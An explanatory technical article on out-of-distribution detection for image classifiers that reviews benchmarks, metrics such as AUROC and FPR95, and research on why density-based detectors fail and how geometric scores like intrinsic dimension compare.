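# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by geometry rather than density, from few examples and across domains

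## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector judged?

Developers train a machine-learning system on some examples and measure its accuracy on others of the same kind, but in use the system also receives other kinds of input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging those inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. Inputs that the system should treat as familiar are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD.

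An ordinary image classifier does not detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by itself. It divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on, and often gives most of it to one class even when the image belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and treats anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition as closely related tasks with much the same aim. The survey covers several families of methods, including density-based methods, which estimate how probable an input is under the familiar data, and distance-based methods, which measure how far it lies from familiar examples. Distance is the simplest geometric property a detector can use. Other geometric detectors use directions, dimensions or the shape of a path.

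### A shoe, a new camera and a missing disease

A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into a fixed list of diagnoses returns a diagnosis from that list for every photograph. It does so even if the photograph shows a shoe, a lesion photographed with a camera that supplied none of the training images, or a disease that was missing from the training data.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, draw much the same distinction for X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. They separate three kinds of input: those unrelated to the task, those acquired or prepared differently, and those showing conditions absent from the training data. The last two kinds are common in dermatology. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, count images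 from unfamiliar hardware and clinics as OOD, as well as images of unknown diseases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) points out that no training set can include every skin disease, because some are extremely rare.

The new camera causes a change of domain, or covariate shift. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, but p(y | x), the probability that y is the correct label for image x, stays the same. The missing disease causes a change of class, or semantic shift, because its label had probability zero in the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines both shifts this way. The shoe changes both domain and class. A clinic might also see more melanomas than before. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) excludes such label shifts because they change the mix of cases more than the kind of image.

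Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images from the new camera. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, argue that it should not, because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. They call such images covariate-shifted ID. Yang and colleagues describe detecting new classes as the mainstream aim, but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model may need to reject anything that departs from its training data. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, go further and test whether detectors can tell images from a different scanner apart from the original data, because, they argue, hospitals often lack the data to make a model robust to the change.

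Whether to flag a familiar class photographed with a new camera seems to be up to whoever runs the classifier. An alarm is useful if they have not checked the classifier's accuracy on that camera, and a nuisance otherwise. They have to decide before testing a detector, because existing detectors do not reliably distinguish new classes from changes in appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely heavily on covariate shift even though they are meant to find new classes. They do well when images of new classes also look very different, but they wrongly flag familiar classes whose appearance has changed.

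Zhang and colleagues formally define one distribution as OOD relative to another if some region holds nearly all of the first and almost none of the second. Their regions contain pairs of image and label, so a new label is enough to make a case OOD, even if the image is ordinary. But a detector receives only the image, so it cannot distinguish a new disease from an old one that looks the same, even though the definition does.

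### Near and far

Near-OOD inputs resemble the familiar data in kind, and far-OOD inputs do not. For the skin classifier, the missing disease is near-OOD and the shoe is far-OOD. In Gutbrod and colleagues' grading of tissue images, images from another device count as covariate-shifted ID, other cancer types as near-OOD, and cells from a different medical application with a different stain as far-OOD. They make an exception for CT scans of the same patients with the same diagnoses, which they count as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI scans cannot be expected to classify them.

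Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. Cao and colleagues used frontal chest X-rays with ten findings as the familiar data and held back four other conditions as the unfamiliar data. Many methods could detect unrelated images and wrong views of the chest, but none was significantly more accurate than chance on the held-back conditions across all the repeated trials. *DIAGNOSE* (2022) similarly treats everyday photographs among skin lesions as the easy case and blurred or badly cropped images as a harder one.

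The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a convention. For small photographs of objects, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, they found content too ambiguous and grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how hard they were for detectors, so near-OOD inputs are hard by definition. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) avoids this circularity by sorting datasets into near, mid and far according to distances between them in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions.

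### From an image to an alarm

A detector computes a number from the input, called the detector score, and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean more unfamiliar inputs, the detector raises an alarm whenever the score reaches the threshold. Moving the threshold changes the number of alarms but not how the score ranks the inputs, so the quality of the score and the choice of threshold are separate problems.

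A detector could use low density as its score. Density is probability per unit of volume, much as population density is people per square kilometre. The probability of a region depends on both its density and its volume, just as a large, thinly settled province can hold more people than a crowded village. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions (three colour values per pixel), where volume behaves unintuitively. A generative model can estimate the density there, but such models sometimes assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

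The other candidate starts from a representation, the vector of numbers that a trained network computes from an input before producing its output. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for instance, use the activations in a classifier's second-to-last layer. Two photographs of the same lesion, one shifted by a few pixels, may differ at almost every pixel and still have nearly the same representation. A simple geometric detector computes representations for a reference set of familiar examples and for the new input. Its score is the distance from the new vector to the nearest reference vector. This score can only reflect differences that the representation preserves. If the network's features omit the detail that distinguishes a new disease, images of that disease will lie among the familiar examples.

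### The few-shot cross-domain task

Developers usually build a detector for one domain from tens of thousands of in-distribution (ID) examples, then start again for the next domain. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) poses the harder problem of detecting out-of-distribution inputs across domains from few examples, and proposes a method for it called UFCOD.

- **Frozen:** one model, whose parameters never change after its original training. In UFCOD it is a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from images), trained on pictures of faces.
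- **Supplied:** a small set of ID examples from the new domain, between 80 and 150 images in their experiments. The images carry no class labels, but someone has to vouch that they are familiar.
- **Unknown:** what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. The detector gets no OOD examples.

The base distribution, which is the data the frozen model was trained on, can differ from the ID data, which are whatever the operator declares familiar. Here the base distribution is faces, but the ID data might be skin lesions, and the method has to work even though the frozen model was not trained on lesions. Li and colleagues test UFCOD on twelve pairs of ID and OOD datasets. In four of them, the ID data are the same collection of faces the diffusion model was trained on, so only the other eight are strictly cross-domain.

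### The image datasets

The same few image datasets recur in this literature, mostly at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, all colour photographs, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but a hundred other classes. SVHN contains house numbers, labelled by digit. CelebA contains celebrity faces, with 163,000 training images by Li and colleagues' count. Textures contains close-up patterns and surfaces.

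When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, CIFAR-100 is the standard near-OOD test, while SVHN and Textures are far-OOD. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) explain in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are disjoint but similar. CIFAR-10 has trucks and automobiles, for example, and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. Li and colleagues mistakenly describe CIFAR-100 as a superset of CIFAR-10's classes, which would make many of the "unfamiliar" images familiar.

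### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen ID input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the detector consistently ranks the two groups backwards. AUROC depends only on rankings, so it needs no threshold. FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at a threshold set to catch 95% of OOD inputs.

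UFCOD's average AUROC over its twelve pairs is 0.937, which sounds close to perfect. To see what it could mean in alarms, suppose that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for ID inputs and d for OOD inputs. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then normal too, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

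where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.937 requires d / √2 ≈ 1.53, hence d ≈ 2.16. To catch 95% of the OOD inputs, the threshold must sit 1.64 standard deviations below their mean, at about 0.52. Roughly 30% of ID scores lie above that point. So the detector flags nearly a third of familiar inputs.

Results for individual dataset pairs differ widely from the average. The same calculation gives almost no false alarms for CelebA against SVHN, where UFCOD's AUROC rounds to 1, but a false-alarm rate of about 93% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is 0.547.

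Real scores need not be normal, but the rule is sometimes very accurate. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which describes a different detector, reports an AUROC of 91.81% and an FPR95 of 37.26% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and the rule predicts an FPR95 of 37%. It can also be far off. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) lists two results for CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 94.1% and 94.2%, for which the rule predicts 28 or 29%. The measured FPR95 values are 40.8% and 23.4%.

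Those last two figures use a different convention, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. Hendrycks and colleagues set the detector to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measure the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags. Liang and colleagues instead set it to accept 95% of ID inputs and measure the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) and Gutbrod and colleagues also use this second convention. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, in *OpenOOD* (2022), treated ID as the positive class, and version 1.5 switched to OOD. In a normal model, the two conventions give the same error rate if ID and OOD scores have equal spread. If OOD scores spread twice as widely as ID scores, an AUROC of 0.937 corresponds to an error rate of 45% under the first convention and 19% under the second.

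Neither metric reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and the detector has the 30% false-alarm rate of the worked example. It catches 95 of the OOD images and raises about 3,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 32 is real. Hendrycks and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportions, but they test with one OOD example for every five ID examples. A clinic would probably see a far smaller share of OOD images.

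FPR95 in the first sense also assumes a threshold that an operator can't set in the few-shot task, because finding the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires OOD inputs. An operator with only familiar examples can use a separate calibration set to choose a threshold that few of them exceed, but even that false-alarm rate is uncertain when the set is small. The operator still won't know what share of OOD inputs the detector will catch at that threshold.

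## Why do density models rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones?

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that generative models trained only on images of animals and vehicles gave higher density to house numbers than to animals and vehicles. We would expect the house numbers to get low density, which is why low density seems a sensible detector score. Training raises the density of the training images, and density has to add up to 1 over all possible images, so it has to fall elsewhere.

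Three kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs all gave higher density to the house numbers in SVHN than to the photographs they had learned from. The first, Glow, is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a vector resembling random noise. The second, PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The third, a variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it.

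Density is usually reported in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Fewer bits mean higher density. Glow averaged 3.39 bits on its training images, 3.46 on CIFAR-10 images it had not seen, and 2.39 on the house numbers in SVHN. Each image has 3,072 values, so a gap of about one bit per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The density of a typical SVHN image is therefore around 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Similarly, a Glow model trained on small grey pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) averaged 2.96 bits on unseen clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits (MNIST).

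The failure disappears when the datasets swap roles. Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 lower density than SVHN. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, measured both directions with diffusion models. Using low density to detect unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of 0.064 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and SVHN the unfamiliar one, and 0.996 when the roles were reversed. Testing only the second pairing would therefore make the detector look nearly perfect.

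Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged, and the gap was there throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. They then looked at the two parts of a flow's density. If the network f turns image x into the vector f(x), then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is a standard normal density and the second term measures how much the network stretches space around x. House numbers did slightly worse than photographs on the first term and much better on the second. But when the researchers trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, house numbers still came out on top.

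Their own explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less. For the equal-stretch version of Glow, they approximated the difference in average log-density between SVHN and CIFAR-10 as

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, the α's depend on the network's parameters, and σ² is the variance of p_Z. The expression can't be negative whatever the parameters are, so retraining would not remove the gap. It also implies that greyer images have higher density, and pulling pixel values towards mid-grey did raise the density of both datasets. The approximation is accurate only near the average image and does not cover ordinary Glow, whose stretch varies from image to image.

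### Typical sets

A tight cluster in the middle of a wide one gets high density in any number of dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, the densest point can also lie where samples almost never fall.

A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but its samples lie far from there. A sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so samples lie near radius √3,072 ≈ 55, nearly all of them within two units of it. The density at the origin is e^1,536, or about 10^667, times the density at that radius. Samples still land in this shell, called the typical set, because it has so much more volume. For images, the counterpart of the origin is something like a blank picture. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of a single constant colour had the highest density of all under their CIFAR-10 model,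 at 0.589 bits per dimension.

On this account, a detector should flag both unusually low and unusually high density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives good evidence for this. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10, and flagging low-density images gave an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, so the failure doesn't require a badly behaved neural network. Flagging images whose density was far from the familiar median in either direction raised the AUROC to 0.76. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the same change raised it from 0.16 to 0.69. It also lowered the AUROC for celebrity faces from 0.88 to 0.77, because faces already had low density and the two-sided test adds false alarms on high-density images.

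The typical-set argument has less mathematical support for photographs than for the normal distribution. Samples from some special classes of distribution are guaranteed to fall within a narrow range of densities, but Wang and colleagues know of no such guarantee for natural images. An unfamiliar input can also have ordinary density. They give the example of a vector whose first two values lie on a circle of radius √2 and then repeat 1,536 times. Its squared length is exactly 3,072, so it lies in the typical shell, even though it is clearly not random noise.

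They built a different test that catches such repetition. It removes from each image whatever a model can predict and checks whether the remaining values are still correlated. To see if this works on content as well as texture, they compared CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it. The two-sided density test scored 0.57 with PixelCNN++, and the correlation test scored 0.58. The correlation test reached 0.84 when they applied it to a variational autoencoder's errors in reconstructing the images, but it no longer led consistently on artificial images with smaller differences in content.

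### Complexity and entropy

House numbers are also simpler than photographs. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, in formats such as PNG. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-density was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. They note that compressed size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the model's density does.

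A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. It averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour, and measured the density at each step. The density rose at every step. None of these images resembles anything in CIFAR-10, so the rise can't come from growing familiarity.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, connect complexity to a standard identity. If images come from a distribution Q, their average log-density under a model P is

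E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how badly the model P fits the data distribution Q. The entropy H(Q) measures how spread out Q is and does not depend on the model. The model can fit an unfamiliar dataset badly and still assign it high density if the dataset's entropy is low enough.

Even a perfect density model can rate unfamiliar data as more likely than familiar data. Suppose the familiar data follow a standard normal distribution, the unfamiliar data follow a normal distribution with the same centre and half the spread, and the model matches the familiar distribution exactly. In each dimension, the unfamiliar data's lower entropy raises their average log-density by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 relative to the familiar data, while the KL divergence lowers it by 0.32. The net gain is 0.375 per dimension, or 1,152 units of natural log-density over 3,072 dimensions.

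The two distributions in that example overlap, but those of animal photographs and house-number crops probably don't. If no image could come from both datasets, a perfect model of one would give images from the other zero density, and the KL divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that real models' high densities for house numbers therefore suggest imperfect fit. They ran no experiments to compare the two terms, since entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Entropy explains why simple images have an advantage, but not why a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers any appreciable density.

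### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for that something inside the flows. They studied flows built from coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels alone and uses them to change the others:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s),

where a small network computes t and s from the unchanged pixels. The sum of the s values is the layer's contribution to the stretch term, so training favours large s. But a large s also magnifies whatever is inside the bracket, and large outputs have low density under p_Z. The layer can only afford a large s if t nearly cancels the old value. To do that, the small network has to predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

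In the standard design, hidden and visible pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. Each hidden pixel therefore has visible neighbours, which usually have similar colours to it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that had learned this from images of clothing also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. Images of house numbers are especially easy to predict because they contain large patches of one colour.

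They tested the explanation by making this shortcut harder. One design hid whole halves of the image and waited longer before using information about each half again, because early layers could otherwise pass it to later ones. Another added a narrow bottleneck to the small networks. With either change, the models assigned higher density to clothing than to digits. When the training data were celebrity faces, both changes improved the ranking, but house numbers still had slightly higher density than faces.

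They also trained flows on image features instead of raw pixels. EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, turned each image into a representation of 1,792 numbers. Flows trained on SVHN or CelebA features had AUROCs close to 1 against the other datasets. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features had an AUROC of only 0.73 against SVHN, which is poor for a far-OOD pair but much better than the result with raw pixels.

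Training doesn't correct the shortcut because, as Kirichenko and colleagues prove, the training objective doesn't determine how much density a model gives to other images. Balls around the training images can be made small enough that together they hold at most half of a model's probability. A second model can keep the same density inside those balls and move the remaining probability into tiny balls around any other images. Shrinking these new balls raises the density of the other images without limit. Both models score equally on the objective because they give the training images the same density, so which one is learned depends on the architecture and training procedure. Flows can tell datasets apart when trained to raise the density of one and lower that of the other, but this requires examples of the unfamiliar data.

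PixelCNN, variational autoencoders and diffusion models have no coupling layers, yet they fail in much the same way, as does Wang and colleagues' plain normal distribution. The evidence from coupling layers therefore doesn't establish the broader idea for other models. The idea may well still hold, since a normal distribution fitted to pixels contains only averages and pairwise correlations. Kamkari and colleagues say that existing work doesn't conclusively explain why diffusion models also fail this way.

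### Low local intrinsic dimension

Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high density to images of house numbers but never generate them. Kamkari and colleagues argue that this happens because the density is concentrated in regions too thin to hold much probability.

They illustrate it with a mixture of two normal distributions in three dimensions. The main one is a flat disc, with spread σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The outlying one is a needle, with spread σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two. The needle has a small weight δ, which is the share of samples that come from it. Suppose σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001. The density at the centre of each part is its weight divided by (2π)^1.5 times the product of its three spreads:

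- **Disc:** 0.999 / (15.75 × 0.0001) ≈ 634
- **Needle:** 0.001 / (15.75 × 0.00000001) ≈ 6,350

The needle is ten times as dense as the disc is at its centre, but it supplies only one sample in a thousand. The needle is denser whenever its thickness ε is less than about σδ, so a thin enough needle is denser than the disc however small its weight.

Images can have many more thin directions, so each one need not be nearly as thin. If the unfamiliar data have 100 fewer dimensions than the familiar data, and their thickness in each missing dimension is half the familiar data's spread, their density is multiplied by 2^100, or about 10^30. Even with a weight of one in 10^30, the unfamiliar region would still be slightly denser than the familiar one.

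The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of directions in which data spread out around it, which is two for the disc and one for the needle. Simple images such as house numbers plausibly have a lower local intrinsic dimension than varied photographs, which would explain why models trained on photographs rate house numbers as more likely, but not the reverse. If the unfamiliar images had a higher dimension than the familiar ones, a model that gave them high density would also give them a lot of probability, and so would generate them.

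The detector needs this dimension for a single new image. Nearest neighbours in the training data won't do, because an unfamiliar image has none. Kamkari and colleagues instead adapt a method by Stanczuk and colleagues (2022) that uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns the score function, the gradient of the log-density, for noisy images. When the noise is slight, this gradient points from the noisy image straight back towards the surface on which clean images lie, at right angles to it. The procedure is:

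1. Make many slightly noisy copies of the image, more than it has pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient at each copy, with a small correction for the type of diffusion model.
3. Put the gradients side by side in a matrix and count its singular values above a cutoff. This is the number of independent directions in which the gradients point away from the surface.
4. Subtract that count from the total number of dimensions.

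For a 32 by 32 colour image, the first step takes more than 3,072 evaluations of the network. The cutoff is chosen so that the average dimension of 80 training images agrees with a simpler estimate from nearest neighbours in the training set. In a flow, where the same count uses the singular values of the network's derivative, choosing the cutoff this way raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from about 0.73 with a fixed cutoff to 0.936.

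The detector accepts an image only if its log-density and its estimated dimension each exceed a threshold, and flags all others. With diffusion models, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944 and left it at 0.996 in the reverse direction. For clothing against digits, the AUROC rose from 0.240 to 0.912.

Detection of near-OOD inputs barely improved. The score for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.528 to 0.560, and the score for CIFAR-10 against a shrunken version of ImageNet stayed below 0.5. This roughly fits the explanation, since there's no obvious reason for one set of varied photographs to have a lower dimension than another.

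The reported AUROCs also overstate how well the method would work in practice. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false-alarm rate with many different pairs, and Kamkari and colleagues use whichever pair catches the most unfamiliar images. An operator without OOD examples can't make that choice. Choosing the best pair also ensures that the result is never worse than density alone, because the dimension threshold can be set to flag nothing. In their flow experiments, dimension alone gives the full AUROC of 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.014 when the datasets swap roles and detection depends entirely on density. The operator would have to set both thresholds without knowing which one would catch the unfamiliar images. The dimension estimate does improve detection, though. When they paired density with the size of its gradient instead, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against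 SVHN was 0.722.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blamed poorly fitted models in 2021. Kamkari and colleagues disagree, because models also give their own generated images lower density than house numbers, and a model presumably fits its own output. This is good evidence that a region can have high density but low probability. It does not explain why such a thin, dense region coincides with house numbers, and for that Kamkari and colleagues turn to the local pixel patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues describe. Both explanations seem necessary. Shared pixel patterns lead the model to assign high density to house numbers, and the region's low dimension allows the density to be high without the model ever generating one.

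### What the repairs need

Several researchers have kept the density and tried to correct it, most commonly with a likelihood ratio. The detector score is log r(x) − log p(x), where p(x) is the density under the original model P and r(x) is the density under a more general reference model R. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that when this score is averaged over unfamiliar images with distribution Q, the entropy of Q cancels, leaving KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R). The score is useful only if R fits the unfamiliar images about as well as it fits the familiar ones.

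In 2019, Ren and colleagues trained the reference model on randomly altered copies of the familiar images, hoping it would learn only their backgrounds. Serrà and colleagues object that this adds two settings to tune and requires both models to capture the background equally well. An operator would also have to retrain both models for every domain.

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the reference instead. Their score is the bits per dimension under the model minus the bits per dimension after compression. It needs no extra training, only a lossless compressor that suits the type of data. With Glow, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950, and against CIFAR-100 from 0.582 to 0.736.

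The second gain is less impressive than it looks because Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the familiar inputs. Unseen CIFAR-10 images, which a detector should treat as familiar, had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 comes from its images being new to the model. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.514 for unseen CIFAR-10 images and only 0.535 for CIFAR-100.

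The compressor also helps only if unfamiliar images are simpler than the model's density implies. Wang and colleagues built artificial image sets in which the unfamiliar images were slightly more complex than the familiar ones. On one of these sets, the method failed completely with an autoregressive model, which, like PixelCNN, predicts pixels in sequence.

Kamkari and colleagues retested both corrections in the easy direction, where density already works. The AUROCs below are for flows, with each correction's weight set to its best value.

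| Detector | CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN unfamiliar | CIFAR-10 familiar, CelebA unfamiliar | SVHN familiar, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar | SVHN familiar, CelebA unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood ratio with altered images | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Density and dimension thresholds | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

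Both corrections make the easy cases worse. An operator would need to know in advance whether unfamiliar images will be simpler or more complex than familiar ones, which they usually don't know.

Typicality tests need less knowledge of this kind, because they flag inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. But they need enough familiar examples to establish what density is normal. A later version by Nalisnick's group judges whole batches of inputs, which makes small shifts in density easier to detect. It assumes that each batch is entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar, which Kirichenko and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications. No typicality test can detect unfamiliar data whose densities match those of the familiar data.

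### Moving a density model to a new domain

All these experiments train the density model on the familiar data. In the cross-domain task, the operator changes what counts as familiar while the model stays frozen, so low density makes even less sense as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose the frozen model was trained on faces, the operator declares CIFAR-10 familiar, and the new inputs are images of house numbers. The average log-density of each dataset depends on its own entropy and its KL divergence from the face model. Neither term compares house numbers with CIFAR-10. The ranking of the two datasets therefore depends on how simple they are and how well they fit a model of faces, while the operator needs to know whether the house numbers differ from CIFAR-10.

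Kamkari and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on the faces in CelebA. When they used low density to detect unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.087 for SVHN house numbers and 0.877 for CIFAR-10 photographs. So house numbers mostly have higher density than faces, and faces mostly have higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs. If an operator declared CIFAR-10 familiar, the detector would rank most house numbers as more familiar than the photographs. It would flag CIFAR-10 very well if the operator declared house numbers familiar instead, even though the model was trained only on faces.

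Density estimates are also less reliable away from the training data, because the training objective barely constrains them there. Wang and colleagues generated 80,000 images from a variational autoencoder, whose true densities they could estimate, and trained two other models on them. They then made unfamiliar images with higher density than the familiar ones under the original autoencoder. Both models ranked the unfamiliar images higher on average, but in one, the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped far more than they should have. In a new domain, even the familiar inputs are away from the training data.

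With a reference set of a hundred familiar images, the operator could measure the frozen model's density on each and flag any input whose density is far above or below their usual range. This should catch many of the house numbers, but it would probably do little for near-OOD inputs, since the two-sided test barely beat guessing on CIFAR-100 classes even with a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

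## Is a geometric score really different from a density score?

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that even a perfect density model isn't enough to determine which inputs are anomalous, because the density at a point depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Distances also depend on coordinates, and several of the most common geometric scores are density estimates in another space. Geometric and density scores therefore differ less than they first appear to, though some differences remain.

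### Density depends on the coordinates

A computer can store a photograph as brightness values or as their logarithms. It can convert either version into the other, so both contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh point out that an ideal classifier would give both versions the same label, and they apply this requirement to anomaly detection. Their invariance principle is that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector should classify an input the same way after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.

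Density breaks this principle. Where f stretches the space around x, the same probability occupies more volume, so the density falls:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures the stretch, as it does in the formula for a flow's density.

Suppose the familiar data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution. The density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.00013 at 4, about 3,000 times lower, so a density detector would flag 4. Now replace each x with u = F(x), where F is the cumulative distribution function, the share of familiar data below x. The slope of F at x is p(x), so

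p_new(u) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

at every point. The value 0 becomes 0.5, the value 4 becomes 0.99997, and they are now equally dense. A two-sided typicality test fails as well, because every point has exactly the average density. The same construction works in many dimensions if it treats the coordinates one at a time, using the distribution of each given the earlier ones.

Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. A suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So requiring the representation to follow a standard normal distribution, as many generative models do, doesn't help.

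Switching between familiar coordinate systems can also move the peak. In Cartesian coordinates, the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its peak at the origin. In polar coordinates, which give a point's distance r from the origin and a set of angles, the density for any fixed angles is proportional to r^3,071 · e^(−r²/2). This is largest at r = √3,071 ≈ 55, the radius of the typical shell. For this distribution, then, a typicality test in Cartesian coordinates does roughly what a low-density test does in polar coordinates.

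The argument assumes that the density of familiar data is positive everywhere. A point with zero density would have zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model could flag it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. This is true, but the density at some points could still be so small that only a very contrived change of coordinates would hide it.

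### What a choice of coordinates assumes

In practice, people choose coordinates using real knowledge about the problem rather than contrived ones, but even reasonable choices can change where the density is highest. A laboratory might record a hormone's concentration, or its logarithm if the staff believe ratios matter more than amounts. If the natural logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the density of the logarithm peaks at the median patient's value, but the density of the concentration peaks at only 0.37 times the median.

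Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this objection precise. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible ranking of inputs is by the ratio of their OOD density to their ID density. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, their density is constant, so ranking by low ID density gives the highest AUROC that any detector could reach. Choosing coordinates therefore means guessing where unfamiliar inputs will fall, and the laboratory that takes logarithms is guessing that anomalies are spread evenly across ratios.

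For raw pixels, it is a bad guess that OOD images are evenly distributed. An image drawn evenly from all possible 32 by 32 images is coloured static, so low pixel density is the ideal test for telling photographs from static, but OOD images such as house numbers look nothing like static. Järve and colleagues suspect that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them would seem to require knowing the OOD distribution in advance.

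Their experiments compare density scores for the same data in two coordinate systems. They trained a diffusion model on an image classifier's features and used it to map each feature vector reversibly into a space where familiar data should follow a normal distribution. In each space, they treated low density as a sign that an input was out-of-distribution. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the AUROC for near-OOD inputs was 0.522 in the feature space and 0.591 in the normal space. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and far-OOD inputs, the feature space was slightly better, at 0.794 against 0.781.

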